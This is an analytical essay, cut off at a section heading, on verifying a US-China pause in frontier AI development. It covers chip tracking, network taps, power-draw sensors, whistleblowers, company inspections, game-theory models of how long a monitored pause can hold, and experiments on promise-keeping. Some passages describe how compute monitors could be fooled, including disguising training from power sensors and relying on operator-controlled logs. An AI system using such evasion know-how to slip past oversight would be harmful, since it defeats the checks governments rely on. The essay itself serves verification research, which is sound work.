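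Nobody has a complete record of AI chips. China has built several large computing clusters with smuggled hardware, including some of Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips, according to Hindustan Times' *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*. DeepSeek is reportedly training its next flagship model on chips from China's Huawei. American sales records would miss both the smuggled chips and Huawei's, so an agreement would need Beijing to disclose its manufacturers' records.

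Tracing chips after a sale can also take years. In 2024, the US Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. American agents and Singapore police made on-site checks. The case was still open in November 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). The chip rule Washington issued that month also requires overseas data centres serving Chinese companies to identify their end users. Those records could help a future verifier, though Beijing is unlikely to treat an American export-control register as neutral.

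A limit on building very large data centres would be the simplest promise to check. *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence*, an August 2026 post on the blog Continuations, proposes a limit modelled on nuclear inspections, under which countries would declare their gigawatt-scale sites, account for their chips and admit inspectors. Sites that size are visible from space and give off a lot of heat. The post argues that self-improving AI depends on huge additions of capacity, so even this coarse limit would cause a significant delay. But developers could still use every existing chip for research, so the limit wouldn't slow them until they ran short.

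### Six layers of checks

Baker and colleagues sort the available methods into six layers. Each layer could in principle carry out all four checks, so the agreement could survive if one layer failed.

| Layer | Who must cooperate | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | Chip designers, manufacturers and data-centre operators | Some on sale, but probably not secure against a hostile state |
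| Network taps | Operators, and both governments to vet the devices | Detailed designs and small pilots |
| Physical sensors | Operators, and both governments to vet the devices | Laboratory tests on single chips |
| Whistleblower programmes | Employers and their government | Could start soon |
| Staff interviews | Employers and their government | Could start soon |
| National intelligence | Nobody in the monitored country | Already in use |

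**Security features inside chips.** A chip can be designed to start only with approved system software and to sign its results digitally, certifying which code and data produced them. A verifier would check those signatures. Nvidia, Huawei and Google have all built or announced such features. But each government would be trusting hardware that its rival operates and may have designed. Independent researchers have repeatedly broken such protections, and manufacturers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw in a finished chip. Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. The current features also usually cannot handle large-scale training or the biggest models, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers in May 2026.

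**Network taps** record data as it passes between chips, or between a data centre and the outside world. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a design for a tap on the connections at a data centre's edge. It would turn all traffic into hashes, short fingerprints that change if anyone alters the data. The verifier would receive only the hashes, and the operator would keep the data. The verifier could later pick hashes at random and require the operator to submit the matching data to a secure facility, which would rerun the work and report whether it complied.

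Random sampling makes this affordable. If a fraction *p* of the records is false, *k* random checks will find at least one false record with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

If one record in a thousand is false, checking 3,200 records gives a 96 percent chance of finding a false one, however many records there are. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months. Their design does not cover undeclared sites. It monitors for the results of hidden work leaving the building, so it would not directly detect the work itself.

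Some verification hardware is already running. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the engineering firm Amodo, describes a pilot that combines network taps with rerun computations on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. A startup called Lucid Computing is testing several methods on racks of H100 servers. A government-funded team tries to defeat them and publishes what it finds, including failures. Both companies make their money building these tools, so the outside team's results will be more informative than the companies' own optimistic assessments.

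**Physical sensors.** A verifier could measure how much electricity the chips use and check whether the declared work accounts for it. It would also rerun random pieces of that work to confirm the reported results. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe to the power supply of one H200 chip and recorded the current while the chip ran 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of work. From five seconds of current, their software could tell training from inference (running a finished model) and from non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, even for models that were new to it. When they tried four ways of disguising training, the software detected at least 99 percent of cases for three of them, but did much worse on the fourth until they added another rule.

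Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, built a detector from recordings of permitted work alone and had it flag everything else. In one test, it caught all 188 episodes of hidden training, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. The result depends on the recordings being complete and honest. If they are flawed, the detector can miss training without any sign of trouble. The test also used only one chip and a model far smaller than frontier models.

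One false alarm in 8.8 hours is excellent for a single chip, but at that rate 100,000 chips monitored separately would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors would therefore have to combine readings from many chips. Training should stand out more clearly in the power draw of a whole data centre, because thousands of chips work in step, but *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) has so far tested this only on synthetic data. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) treats the related question of how tightly power readings can limit the amount of hidden computing as an open problem.

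Cloud companies already record their customers' chip-hours, power use and network traffic. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes these records as the most immediately available form of monitoring. They suit domestic regulation better than a treaty, since a rival government would have to trust the company that kept them.

Every technical layer will sometimes raise a false alarm. Cankaya points out in a working paper, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, that a mismatch could come from a violation, a software fault or a cosmic ray that flipped a single bit. The agreement will soon collapse if the verifier treats every fault as cheating, but the checks will deter much less if a cheat can blame every anomaly on a fault. The parties would need to learn from testing what ordinary faults look like, and agree beforehand on how to investigate any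 other anomalies. Cankaya also assumes that guards or cameras would have to protect the equipment, because no known seal or tamper-proof casing is reliable enough against a capable state.

### Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence

The other three layers depend on people and need much less preparation. In a **whistleblower programme**, staff would see part of what their employer had declared and could privately tell a verifier if it was false. The programme could offer anonymity and rewards. Verifiers would also regularly meet employees in person, to make it harder for an employer or government to silence them.

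Frontier AI models have taken many people to build. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta 529 to Llama 3 and Google 1,254 to Gemini. If 300 people know about a violation and each independently has a 1 percent chance of reporting it within a year, the chance that at least one will report it is 95 percent. With 30 people, it falls to 26 percent. Whistleblowing could therefore become less effective if AI takes over more of the research and fewer people are involved.

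Real people do not decide independently whether to report a violation, and a state can choose staff for their loyalty. The Soviet biological weapons programme stayed largely hidden for more than a decade despite its huge staff. Whistleblowing has worked faster at American AI companies. Insiders told reporters that OpenAI had not delivered computing power within a year of promising it. A Chinese engineer who reported a state project would take a much greater risk, and Beijing would have to agree to protect that engineer from its own security services.

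**Interviews** can catch people even if they don't intend to reveal anything. Verifiers would ask many employees similar questions and look for conflicting answers. To protect trade secrets, both sides would agree in advance on a narrow list of subjects. How well this works depends on how well people can coordinate a lie, which nobody has measured for an AI project.

**National intelligence agencies** can watch a country without its permission by recruiting sources, intercepting communications and breaking into networks. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, has often learned of violations from national agencies rather than from its own work. In August 2025 TRT Global relayed a Reuters report that American authorities had secretly put location trackers in selected shipments of AI chips to catch smugglers. The Institute for Progress wants American agencies to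 get better at collecting and analyzing intelligence on foreign AI development.

But other countries cannot easily judge secret evidence, and intelligence agencies make mistakes, as US agencies did about Iraq's weapons. Intelligence is probably most useful for deciding where inspectors should look. The human layers also make the technical ones harder to defeat, since tampering with a sensor or a chip takes skilled people, any of whom might reveal it.

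### Whether access can replace missing technology

Scher and Thiergart, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, judged in 2024 that most verification methods would need years of research. They argued that governments could often make up for this by granting more physical access. For example, inspectors might be able to check a future chip's location remotely by timing its replies to servers in known places, but they can already visit a data centre, count the chips and install cameras.

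Access can also help restrict what chips do. For example, inspectors could confirm that an operator had split its chips into groups of 128 with only slow connections between them. Each group could still run a model that answers customers' questions, but the groups could not efficiently train a large model together. Scher and Thiergart think this would take only minor changes to existing equipment, and inspectors would not need to read code.

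Giving inspectors more access substitutes less well for verification technology when they need to confirm the details of a training run. Someone has to rerun parts of the run on machines that both sides trust, and the two governments would first have to build a facility for this. Otherwise inspectors must read the code and logs themselves, which exposes the secrets the technology was meant to protect. Each year spent developing better tools reduces what a government would have to reveal, but the AI race continues in the meantime.

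Scher and Thiergart also think inspectors might have to monitor fairly small data centres, because several could carry out one large run together. That would require many more visits than Baker and colleagues' focus on large-scale computing suggests. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford's Martin School, gives a more optimistic timetable. It finds that states could verify many agreements without speculative technology, and could verify rules on AI work in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Such an effort had barely begun by summer 2026, when the pilots were still running on individual racks.

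### Inspecting whole companies

Choussat and Khoja (2026), of the Center for AI Safety, argue in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* that nobody needs to wait to begin a slowdown. Their essay appeared a week after the July letter from AI employees. Under their plan, American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies. They would have broad physical access and could read, but not change, internal messages, code, work logs and records of computing use. They could question staff and use AI to search the records for signs of a violation.

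According to Choussat and Khoja, most AI companies already record employees' screens and keystrokes and log their experiments, so they could fairly easily let inspectors see the work. Inspectors could then enforce rules that can't be checked by measuring power use. For example, they could trace the jobs using the most computing power and check whether those jobs were capability research, or limit how long AI agents worked without supervision. To guard against projects outside the inspected companies, governments would compare chipmakers' sales records with declared stocks, and study satellite images and electricity use.

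Choussat and Khoja propose a much more intrusive version of the embedded evaluation that Anthropic has allowed. Their plan would let officials from a rival state read the code, while Anthropic doesn't disclose its models' architecture even to METR.

Theft of methods is therefore an obvious objection. Choussat and Khoja reply that the secrets are leaking anyway, because researchers change jobs and publish their findings, and a determined state can bribe insiders or hack into networks. Yusuf Mahmood told a congressional committee in April 2026 that Chinese companies were part of a state-backed campaign to take American AI technology. But he also put China's frontier capabilities about seven months behind America's. If China could already steal everything it wanted, the gap might be smaller, though China's shortage of advanced chips could also explain the gap. Permission to read the code would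 at least give a rival a reliable source of secrets in place of an uncertain and illegal one.

Human inspectors also remember what they see, as an article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, points out. Both governments can examine software line by line to confirm that it reports only what they have agreed, which they can't do with a person. The nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic have already demonstrated a way to run jointly inspected code on confidential AI material. They demonstrated it with safety tests on a model, which is a much smaller task than monitoring a whole company.

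Choussat and Khoja compare their plan to the inspections in which Americans and Russians counted warheads on each other's bases. Those inspectors didn't learn how to build the weapons, but an inspector with access to an AI company's code and experiments would learn a good deal about how to build its models.

Military work is another difficulty, and their essay does not say how inspectors would handle it. Frontier companies sell to the American armed forces, so a Chinese official reading internal messages might come across military projects. Closing those projects to inspectors would protect the secrets, but then nobody could check them for frontier research, and each government would suspect the other of hiding it there.

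Inspectors would also need time to trust a company's logs, because the company controls the software that produces them. Gargiulo and Kulp put their sensor outside the chip for a similar reason. On-site staff and random checks would help, but both governments would have to learn what normal records look like at companies they had never seen from the inside. The US government could gain some of this experience by placing inspectors in American companies first. It could do this without revealing anything to China, and would find out how many people the job takes.

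Choussat and Khoja are right that missing technology does not make verification impossible, at least for known companies. They expect inspections to begin after a serious shock and to give engineers years to develop less intrusive tools. That sequence is plausible if an accident frightens both governments badly enough. Without such an accident, a government might refuse inspections even if it fully intended to keep the agreement, because the access inspectors would need is so valuable. Better privacy tools would make such a refusal less likely, so they are worth developing even if inspections could start tomorrow.

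### Which promises can be checked

| Promise | How hard to check | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Build no more giant data centres | Easy | Satellite images, power connections and chip sales |
| Carry out a declared training run as described | Fairly easy with good access | Logs and random reruns |
| Do no undeclared training in a known data centre | Harder | Sensors, network taps and inspectors |
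| Use only older models for AI research | Hard | Proof of which model is running, and staff |
| Develop no better training methods | Very hard | Inspectors, whistleblowers and intelligence |
| Still want the agreement next year | Impossible | None |

Better training methods are hard to detect because a researcher can discover one in a small experiment and carry it to another company in their head. Such methods also weaken limits on computing power. If developers needed only a third as much computing each year to get the same result, a training run at a fixed limit could after three years match one that would originally have needed 27 times as much. Either the limit would have to fall, which would bring smaller and less visible sites under the rules, or capabilities would keep growing within it. Baker and colleagues doubt that any fixed limit could prevent violations indefinitely. They see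 verification mainly as a way to understand new capabilities and prepare defences before those capabilities spread.

A company's use of its own models poses a different problem, because the same chips can run a model for a paying customer or for an AI agent designing the next model. A power sensor might identify both as inference, and total computing use would look the same. Cankaya therefore argues that a verifier needs evidence about each piece of work.

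Checking which version of a model is running may soon become easier. The researchers at the May workshop thought current methods could probably prove this. Such proof would also help companies detect tampering, so they have their own reason to want it, and Anthropic has publicly committed to building a prototype. The technique could help enforce a rule that developers use only models at least nine months old for AI research. Inspectors would still have to make sure nobody was using a newer model on a machine outside the system.

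Sensors and inspectors can't establish what a government or company will want next year, as became clear when the United States withdrew from the Iran nuclear deal.

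## How much checking would make a mutual pause hold?

No combination of checks would catch every secret advance, so governments considering a pause must decide how much detection is enough. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, published in November 2026, the economist Li Gan works out an answer for two countries that would each gain by cheating. Monitoring has to be good enough to deter cheating, but cheap enough that both countries will pay for it. In Gan's main example, fairly weak monitoring meets both conditions at first, but they become harder to meet as the pause goes on.

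### The pause in Plan A

Gan wrote the model partly to test Plan A, the scenario in which the United States and China pause from 2035 to 2040. In *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project describes the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction, and says it would delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

*Introducing Plan A* (2026), an Astral Codex Ten blog post by a contributor to the plan, describes how the plan would work. The two governments would jointly control the supply of new AI chips, track down existing ones and move them to licensed data centres that both sides could audit. They would raise a shared limit on AI capabilities, then stop at about the level of the most capable humans. During the pause, AIs of that level would work on alignment inside heavily guarded data centres.

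The plan estimates that the governments could trace 98.5 percent of existing chips. Of today's 20.2 million frontier chips, that would leave about 300,000 untraced, less than a third of the million that Koopmanschap and Barten expect to stay unaccounted for. The plan calculates that a hidden project using 1.5 percent of a country's chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

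Astral Codex Ten calls such a deal "trustless", meaning that each side should gain from it even if it expects the other to cheat as much as it can. According to the post, the deal would probably still weaken within a few decades, because political tensions could end it and better chips and methods would eventually let small, scattered sites train dangerous models.

### How long a leader could stand still

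Gan starts with a leader that pauses alone. The follower is six months behind but needs 12 months to draw level. At first it makes most of its progress through diffusion, by learning methods that the leader has already found. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so it slows as the gap narrows, and the follower has to cover the last stretch mainly through its own research. In the simplest version of the model, catching up takes

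(1/δ) × ln(1 + *u*) months,

where δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month, and *u* is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research when the leader stops. If δ is 13.2 percent and *u* is 3.9, the follower catches up in 12 months.

The leader could therefore pause alone for up to a year. In Gan's scenario, this cuts the chance of a global catastrophe from 80 percent in a full-speed race to 29 percent. A mutual pause of the same length cuts it only slightly further, to 27 percent, but two countries can stay paused longer than one. The risk falls to 7 percent with a 24-month mutual pause and 2.3 percent with a 36-month one.

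These figures assume that the first country to develop AI better than top human experts also ends the danger from the other country's AI. If it does not, a 24-month mutual pause lowers the risk only from 99 to 79 percent.

### What each country gains by cheating

The agreement model uses the same four payoffs as the trust threshold: *C*, *T*, *R* and *S*. Gan sets the value of a country's survival at 1 and the value of strategic control at 4. The two countries share control equally if both pause or both race, while a country that cheats successfully takes all of it. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if only one advances and 40 percent if both do. Developing AI lowers a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2.

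| Outcome for a country | Payoff | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| *C*: both pause | 2.5 | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 |
| *T*: it advances and the other does not respond | 3.2 | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 |
| *R*: both race | 1.0 | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 |
| *S*: it pauses while the other advances | 0.6 | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 |

Since *T* is greater than *C*, this is a prisoner's dilemma, and without monitoring both countries would race.

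### Two limits on monitoring

Suppose one country secretly resumes development. The other has a response window of *w* months in which to act before it loses its position. If monitoring would expose the breach at an average rate of *m* findings a month, the chance of a finding within the window is 1 − e^(−*mw*). After a finding, the other country resumes too, and both get *R*. Without one, the cheat gets *T*. A country does at least as well by keeping the agreement if

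*C* ≥ e^(−*mw*) × *T* + (1 − e^(−*mw*)) × *R*,

which rearranges to

*m* ≥ ξ/*w*, where ξ = ln[(*T* − *R*)/(*C* − *R*)].

Gan's payoffs give ξ = ln(2.2/1.5) = 0.383. With a 12-month window, deterrence needs an average of 0.032 findings a month, or one every 31 months. At that rate, the chance of exposing a breach in time is only 32 percent, but that is enough because a cheater would gain 0.7 by succeeding and lose 1.5 by failing. A secret project with 38 staff would run about the same risk if each person had an independent 1 percent chance of exposing it within a year.

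However, a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time, so a government might not want to rely on its rival making the same calculation. To have a 90 percent chance of exposing a breach in time, it would need 0.192 findings a month, six times as many.

The second limit is how much monitoring the countries will accept. Each gains *C* − *R* by cooperating instead of racing. If each unit of monitoring lowers a country's payoff by η, the countries will accept at most (*C* − *R*)/η. Gan sets η at 27, which gives 1.5/27, or 0.056 findings a month. The monitoring needed for deterrence at the start of the pause lowers each country's payoff by 0.86, leaving it 0.64 better off than in a race. The 90 percent standard would lower it by 5.2, more than three times the gain from cooperating.

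Gan's cost covers the resources that monitoring uses but not what inspectors might learn. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which contains a proposed treaty, acknowledges that verification could leak sensitive information. If a government thought such a leak would harm it by more than 0.64, it would refuse Gan's deal on the first day. Coe and Vaynman blame this trade-off between verification and security for the rarity of arms control.

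Gan also chose the payoffs, and had no evidence on which to base the values for survival and control. Gan values a successful breakout at 3.2, but if it were worth more than about 3.9, no level of monitoring would pass both tests, even at the start. A president who believes that "whoever wins AI, wins" might well value it above 3.9.

### Why the agreement has a clock

During the pause, both countries stop capability research but keep adding chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, which doubles research capacity every year. A follower that starts cheating later begins from the same capability level with more chips, so it needs less time to reach the leader's frozen level. The leader's response window therefore shrinks as the pause continues, even while both countries comply and the capability gap stays the same.

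| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Findings needed per month | Payoff from cooperating, after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.044 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

Each country gets a payoff of 1.0 from racing. After month 18.9, when the window has fallen to 6.9 months, inspectors could still do enough monitoring to deter a breakout, but the cost would bring the payoff from cooperating below 1.0, so the countries would rather race.

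Plan A's pause is to last 60 months, more than three times as long. It might still hold, because joint control of chips could make monitoring much cheaper than Gan assumes. Gan's model also treats a follower as having won once it passes the level at which the leader paused. In Gan's own scenario, a follower that cheated from the first day of a 36-month pause would pass that level, but the leader would still reach the final milestone first after resuming. The model's short timeline therefore applies only if a temporary lead is enough to do lasting harm. Plan A allows a hidden project much longer, a decade, partly because it counts the time to a decisive advantage.

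Soon after Plan A appeared, Tom Davidson raised a similar concern in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. He warned that if the deal broke down, the accumulated chips could greatly speed up an uncontrolled burst of AI self-improvement. A follow-up post, *Additional research for Plan A*, suggests a version of the plan that would mainly limit compute instead of algorithms, which it says would probably be easier to enforce.

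In Gan's model, freezing each country's stock of chips would keep the follower's catch-up time from shrinking during a pause. A ban on new giant data centres would at least slow the shrinking, and is one of the easiest promises to check. But chip stocks are growing because companies want to serve more customers, so a freeze would cost both countries much more than a pause on research alone.

### What would move the date

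*Agreements Have a Clock* recalculates the last month in which cooperation is possible under different assumptions:

| Change to the main example | Last month |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Cannot start |
| Resuming development takes one month | 14.8 |
| Resuming development takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
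| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |

Month 31.8 is the last date the model covers. After that, a 36-month pause would end before a cheat could catch up.

Matched safety research makes cooperation more valuable. Gan assumes that the follower normally learns about safety half as fast as the leader. An agreement could require the follower to match the leader's safety programme and let inspectors verify this. In the example, this cuts the risk during a mutual pause from 10 to 6.8 percent and raises *C* from 2.5 to 2.6. Each country is then less tempted to cheat and will pay more for monitoring. Inspectors might be able to check the safety programme during their visits to monitor the pause, so the extra cost could be small.

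An agreement between near-equal rivals is harder to sustain. A follower six months behind with as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months, so deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. The agreement cannot start unless monitoring costs less than the baseline, and half the baseline is low enough.

If the follower learned nothing from the leader, two countries with equal compute could start an agreement only if the follower were at least 11.6 months behind. The minimum lag would be 7.3 months if the follower had half the leader's compute, and 4.9 months if it had a quarter. The seven-month Chinese lag that Yusuf Mahmood described to Congress would be enough if China had a quarter of America's compute, but not quite enough if it had half.

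When countries have equal capabilities, any secret advance immediately puts the cheater ahead. Whether an agreement can hold then depends on how large a lead would be decisive. If a six-month lead is enough to win, no agreement can start, but if winning takes a 12-month lead, cooperation can last until month 12.4.

These results give Washington a reason to think its chip controls are compatible with a pause, because a weaker follower needs longer to catch up. But a larger lead could make the agreement less attractive to Beijing. If the leader expects 55 percent of the control in an open race instead of half, the follower gains less from cooperating and the last month falls from 18.9 to 10.8. Gan reports the two effects separately, so the model cannot show which would be stronger.

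### Whether the threat to resume is believable

Deterrence works only if the country that kept its promise would resume development after a violation is found. In Gan's example it would, because racing is worth 1.0 to that country and continuing to wait is worth 0.6. The difference of 0.4 is the value of the share of control it recovers by resuming (1.2) minus the extra costs and risks it takes on (0.8).

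A government that fears a race enough cannot credibly make this threat. In Gan's full scenario, where the risks are greater than in the mild example, a race from the start of the pause carries an 80 percent chance of catastrophe. The leader would then rather keep waiting than resume. A follower that knew this could cheat without fear of a response, however closely it was monitored. After 6.1 months of safety research, the risk of a race falls enough to make the threat credible. Cooperation is then possible until month 10.4, when monitoring becomes too expensive.

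A government that fears a race is therefore more believable when it promises to hold back if others do, as *The Manhattan Trap* argues, but less believable when it threatens to resume. Gan does not explain what would make the follower keep its word during those first six months. Plan A proposes "mutually assured compute destruction", according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. That would put the chips themselves at risk, so a government could punish a breach without entering a race it feared.

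The response also has to be fast. In Gan's main example, a delay of more than about five months would rule out the agreement from the start. The United States took five years to leave the INF Treaty after accusing Russia of breaking it.

Finally, Gan assumes that every finding is true and public. Real sensors raise false alarms, and a government accused of cheating would deny it. If inspectors wrongly reported a breach at an average rate of 0.01 a month, there would be a 17 percent chance of at least one false report by month 18.9, and any false report could restart the race.

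### Why expectations still matter

Enough monitoring turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, in which each country does best to pause if it expects the other to pause. But Gan finds that mutual racing remains an equilibrium, meaning that neither country would gain by changing its choice alone. A country that expects its rival to cheat does better by cheating too, because monitoring might detect the rival's cheating too late.

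Applying the trust threshold to Gan's payoffs shows how much confidence each country needs in its rival. If monitoring is just enough to deter a breakout, a country must be certain that its rival will comply, because it gains nothing by complying itself and loses if it is wrong. If the two countries monitor more than this minimum and hold the rate at 0.05 findings a month, the confidence the follower needs in the leader rises from 43 percent at the start of the pause to 55 percent after six months and 76 percent after a year. By month 16, no level of confidence is enough.

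Calling Plan A "trustless" is therefore too strong unless detection is certain and almost immediate. Better monitoring reduces the harm from misplaced trust, but a government would still need some reason to think its rival was not already cheating.

Better monitoring can make a mutual pause harder to achieve if each side can wait for the other to stop first. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two companies that each decide when to stop for good. Each company thinks its rival might be a type that never stops, and learns that its rival has stopped only after a random delay. In one example, each company sees an 8 percent chance that its rival is rational rather than the type that never stops. If the model's unit of time is a year, stopping together and racing forever are both possible outcomes when the average delay is longer than about 2.3 years. When the average delay is between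 seven months and 2.3 years, racing forever is the only possible outcome. When it is shorter than seven months, stopping first becomes worthwhile because a rational rival will soon notice and follow.

When monitoring is moderately fast, each government learns whether the other has paused soon enough to make waiting for proof attractive, but too late to make going first safe. The countries in Gan's model cannot wait, because they choose at the same time. Two governments that began a pause in stages could wait, so a modest improvement in monitoring might delay the first step.

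### Earlier models of AI races

One of the first formal models, by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, has no monitoring or agreement. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) explains, each developer has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, its chance of avoiding disaster. The developer with the highest capability minus safety wins, and a disaster leaves everyone with nothing. Suppose two developers have capabilities of 0.8 and 0.6 and both choose a safety level of 0.5. The stronger one leads with a score of 0.3 to 0.1. The weaker one can win by cutting its safety below 0.3, which gives the stronger one a reason to cut its own.

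The developers choose only once, so neither can respond to what the other does. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) also studied safety choices, but asked how the danger changes when countries are unsure of each other's capabilities. *To regulate or not* (2019) models developers over many rounds, in which unsafe ones move faster and spend less. It assumes that each unsafe developer bears the risk it creates, whereas a loss of control over advanced AI could harm everyone.

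Whether a shared risk of catastrophe restrains anyone depends on the model. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), players fear coming second so much that they race however large the catastrophe would be. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two companies that can see each other's progress and change speed at any time. In their main analysis, only racing is stable when the risk is low. Racing and pacing are both stable at intermediate risk, and mutual racing is no longer stable at high risk.

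The companies in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* can sustain pacing without a treaty or a regulator, because each expects the other to respond if it speeds up. Pacing is harder if they can hide new capabilities until release, because a company that speeds up can then build a larger lead before the other reacts. This obstacle already exists, since OpenAI and Anthropic both have internal models far more powerful than their public ones.

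Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that the race is not a prisoner's dilemma. They start from one in which each country gets 3 if both hold back (*C*) and 2 if both race (*R*), while a country that races alone gets 4 (*T*) and its rival gets 0 (*S*). They lower *R* to 1 because a race raises the risk of war and of losing control over AI. They lower *T* to 3 because a leader may not get far enough ahead to dominate its rivals, who could steal its models or sabotage its data centres. If its rival holds back, a country then does equally well by racing or holding back.

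But if the rival races, racing still scores higher than pausing, by 1 to 0. On these figures, a government with any doubt about its rival would race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use the numbers only to rank outcomes, and they expect cooperation to bring further benefits. If those benefits raised *C* to 4, a government would need only 50 percent confidence that its rival would pause.

They also consider deterring a race by threatening to sabotage a rival's AI projects. They expect this to work only temporarily, because better algorithms and chips will eventually make large data centres unnecessary. Gan's clock quantifies a similar decline.

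The argument about expectations does not depend on exact payoffs. A country that races makes its rival more likely to race, both by threatening it and by convincing it that mutual restraint is impossible. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum wrote in 2025 that no real race had begun, pointing to low government investment in frontier AI and the movement of researchers between countries. Since then Trump has repeatedly described AI as a contest that one country will win. If Beijing expects Washington to act on this view, it has reason to race even under an agreement with enough monitoring.

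## How far should a new pledge move an observer?

Even under a well-monitored pause, each party needs some confidence that the other will comply. A new pledge can add to that confidence, but how much it should add depends on how often people keep such promises and how often people who intend to cheat also make them.

### What experiments show about promises

Economists and psychologists have tested promises for decades by letting strangers talk before they play a prisoner's dilemma for money. If players cared only about their own winnings, talking would not change how they play. Sally (1995), in *Conversation and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, analysed 35 years of these experiments and found that pure self-interest usually fails to explain the results. According to Casal, Mittone and Ploner (2026), in *The Effects of Non-Binding Promises on Sequential Cooperation*, a later review by Daniel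 Balliet found that communication raises cooperation, especially when people meet face to face. Drawing on both reviews, *The Sources of the Communication Gap* (He, Offerman and van de Ven, 2015) puts the average increase in cooperation from meeting and talking at 40 percentage points.

He and colleagues also tested why talking helps. Their players earned 8 each if both cooperated and 4 each if neither did, while a player who defected alone earned 12 and left the other with nothing. When players had to choose before meeting their partner, 21 percent cooperated. Cooperation rose to 43 percent when pairs could talk for two minutes but could not make promises, and to 77 percent when they could say anything. He and colleagues attribute about three-quarters of the total gain to players judging whether their partner was a cooperative person, and the rest to a reluctance to break promises. A government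 reading a company's blog post has far less to judge by than someone talking face to face.

Charness and Dufwenberg (2006), in *Promises and Partnership*, recorded the messages people sent in an experimental game and whether they kept their word. Player A could take a small sure payment or trust player B. If A trusted B, B could either keep $14 and leave A with nothing, or cooperate by keeping $10 and giving A a five-in-six chance of $12. In some sessions B could first send A a written message. Of the 48 Bs who promised to cooperate, 38 did (79 percent), compared with 14 of the 43 who made no promise (33 percent). The promises also convinced people, since 79 percent of As trusted a B who had made one and 37 percent trusted a B who had not.

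These players may have kept their word because the experimenters were watching, but other researchers got statistically indistinguishable results when they repeated the experiment with stricter anonymity (*Comment on "Promises and Partnership"*). Charness and Dufwenberg think people feel guilty about disappointing someone who expects them to cooperate. Vanberg (2008), in *Why do people keep their promises*, concludes instead that people prefer to keep promises for their own sake. The form of the promise also matters. When Charness and Dufwenberg let players send only a ready-made promise or nothing, in *Broken Promises* (2008), the players behaved much as if they could send no message at all.

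Promises also predicted behaviour when more money was at stake. In the final of *Golden Balls*, a British television show, two contestants could talk before each secretly chose to split or steal a jackpot that averaged more than $20,000. If both split, they shared it. If only one stole, that contestant took everything, and if both stole, neither got anything. *Split or Steal?* (van den Assem, van Dolder and Thaler, 2012) reports that 53 percent of 574 finalists split. Those who explicitly promised to split were about 31 percentage points more likely to do so. Yet their opponents were no more likely to split after hearing a promise, perhaps because they could not tell which promises to believe.

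The wording might have helped them. Turmunkh (2017), in *Ambiguity in Social Dilemmas*, sorted the statements of 564 finalists by how definite they were. Of those who said "I will split" or something equally plain, 66 percent split, compared with 48 percent of those who said something like "I want us to split" and 32 percent of those who gave no signal. Once Turmunkh had accounted for everything else a contestant said, neither conditional statements nor "You can trust me" predicted the contestant's choice. Repeating a statement didn't improve the prediction either. Turmunkh's explanation is that people dislike telling outright lies, so those who plan to steal choose words they can later reinterpret as true. *Malleable Lies* (2019), the journal version of this research, also found less cooperation after conditional or indirect statements.

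Many of the 2026 statements about pacing AI resemble the weaker kind. A chief executive's statement that the industry should slow down is closer to "I want us to split" than to "I will split". Who raised the subject may also matter. *Promises and cooperation* (Belot, Bhaskar and van de Ven, 2010) found that on a similar Dutch show, players who volunteered a promise were 50 percentage points more likely to cooperate than players who did not, but promises the host had asked for did not predict behaviour. Altman's promise of embedded evaluators may be closer to the second kind, since he made it within days of Amodei's essay, when reporters and rivals were waiting for his reply.

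### When a company or a state makes the promise

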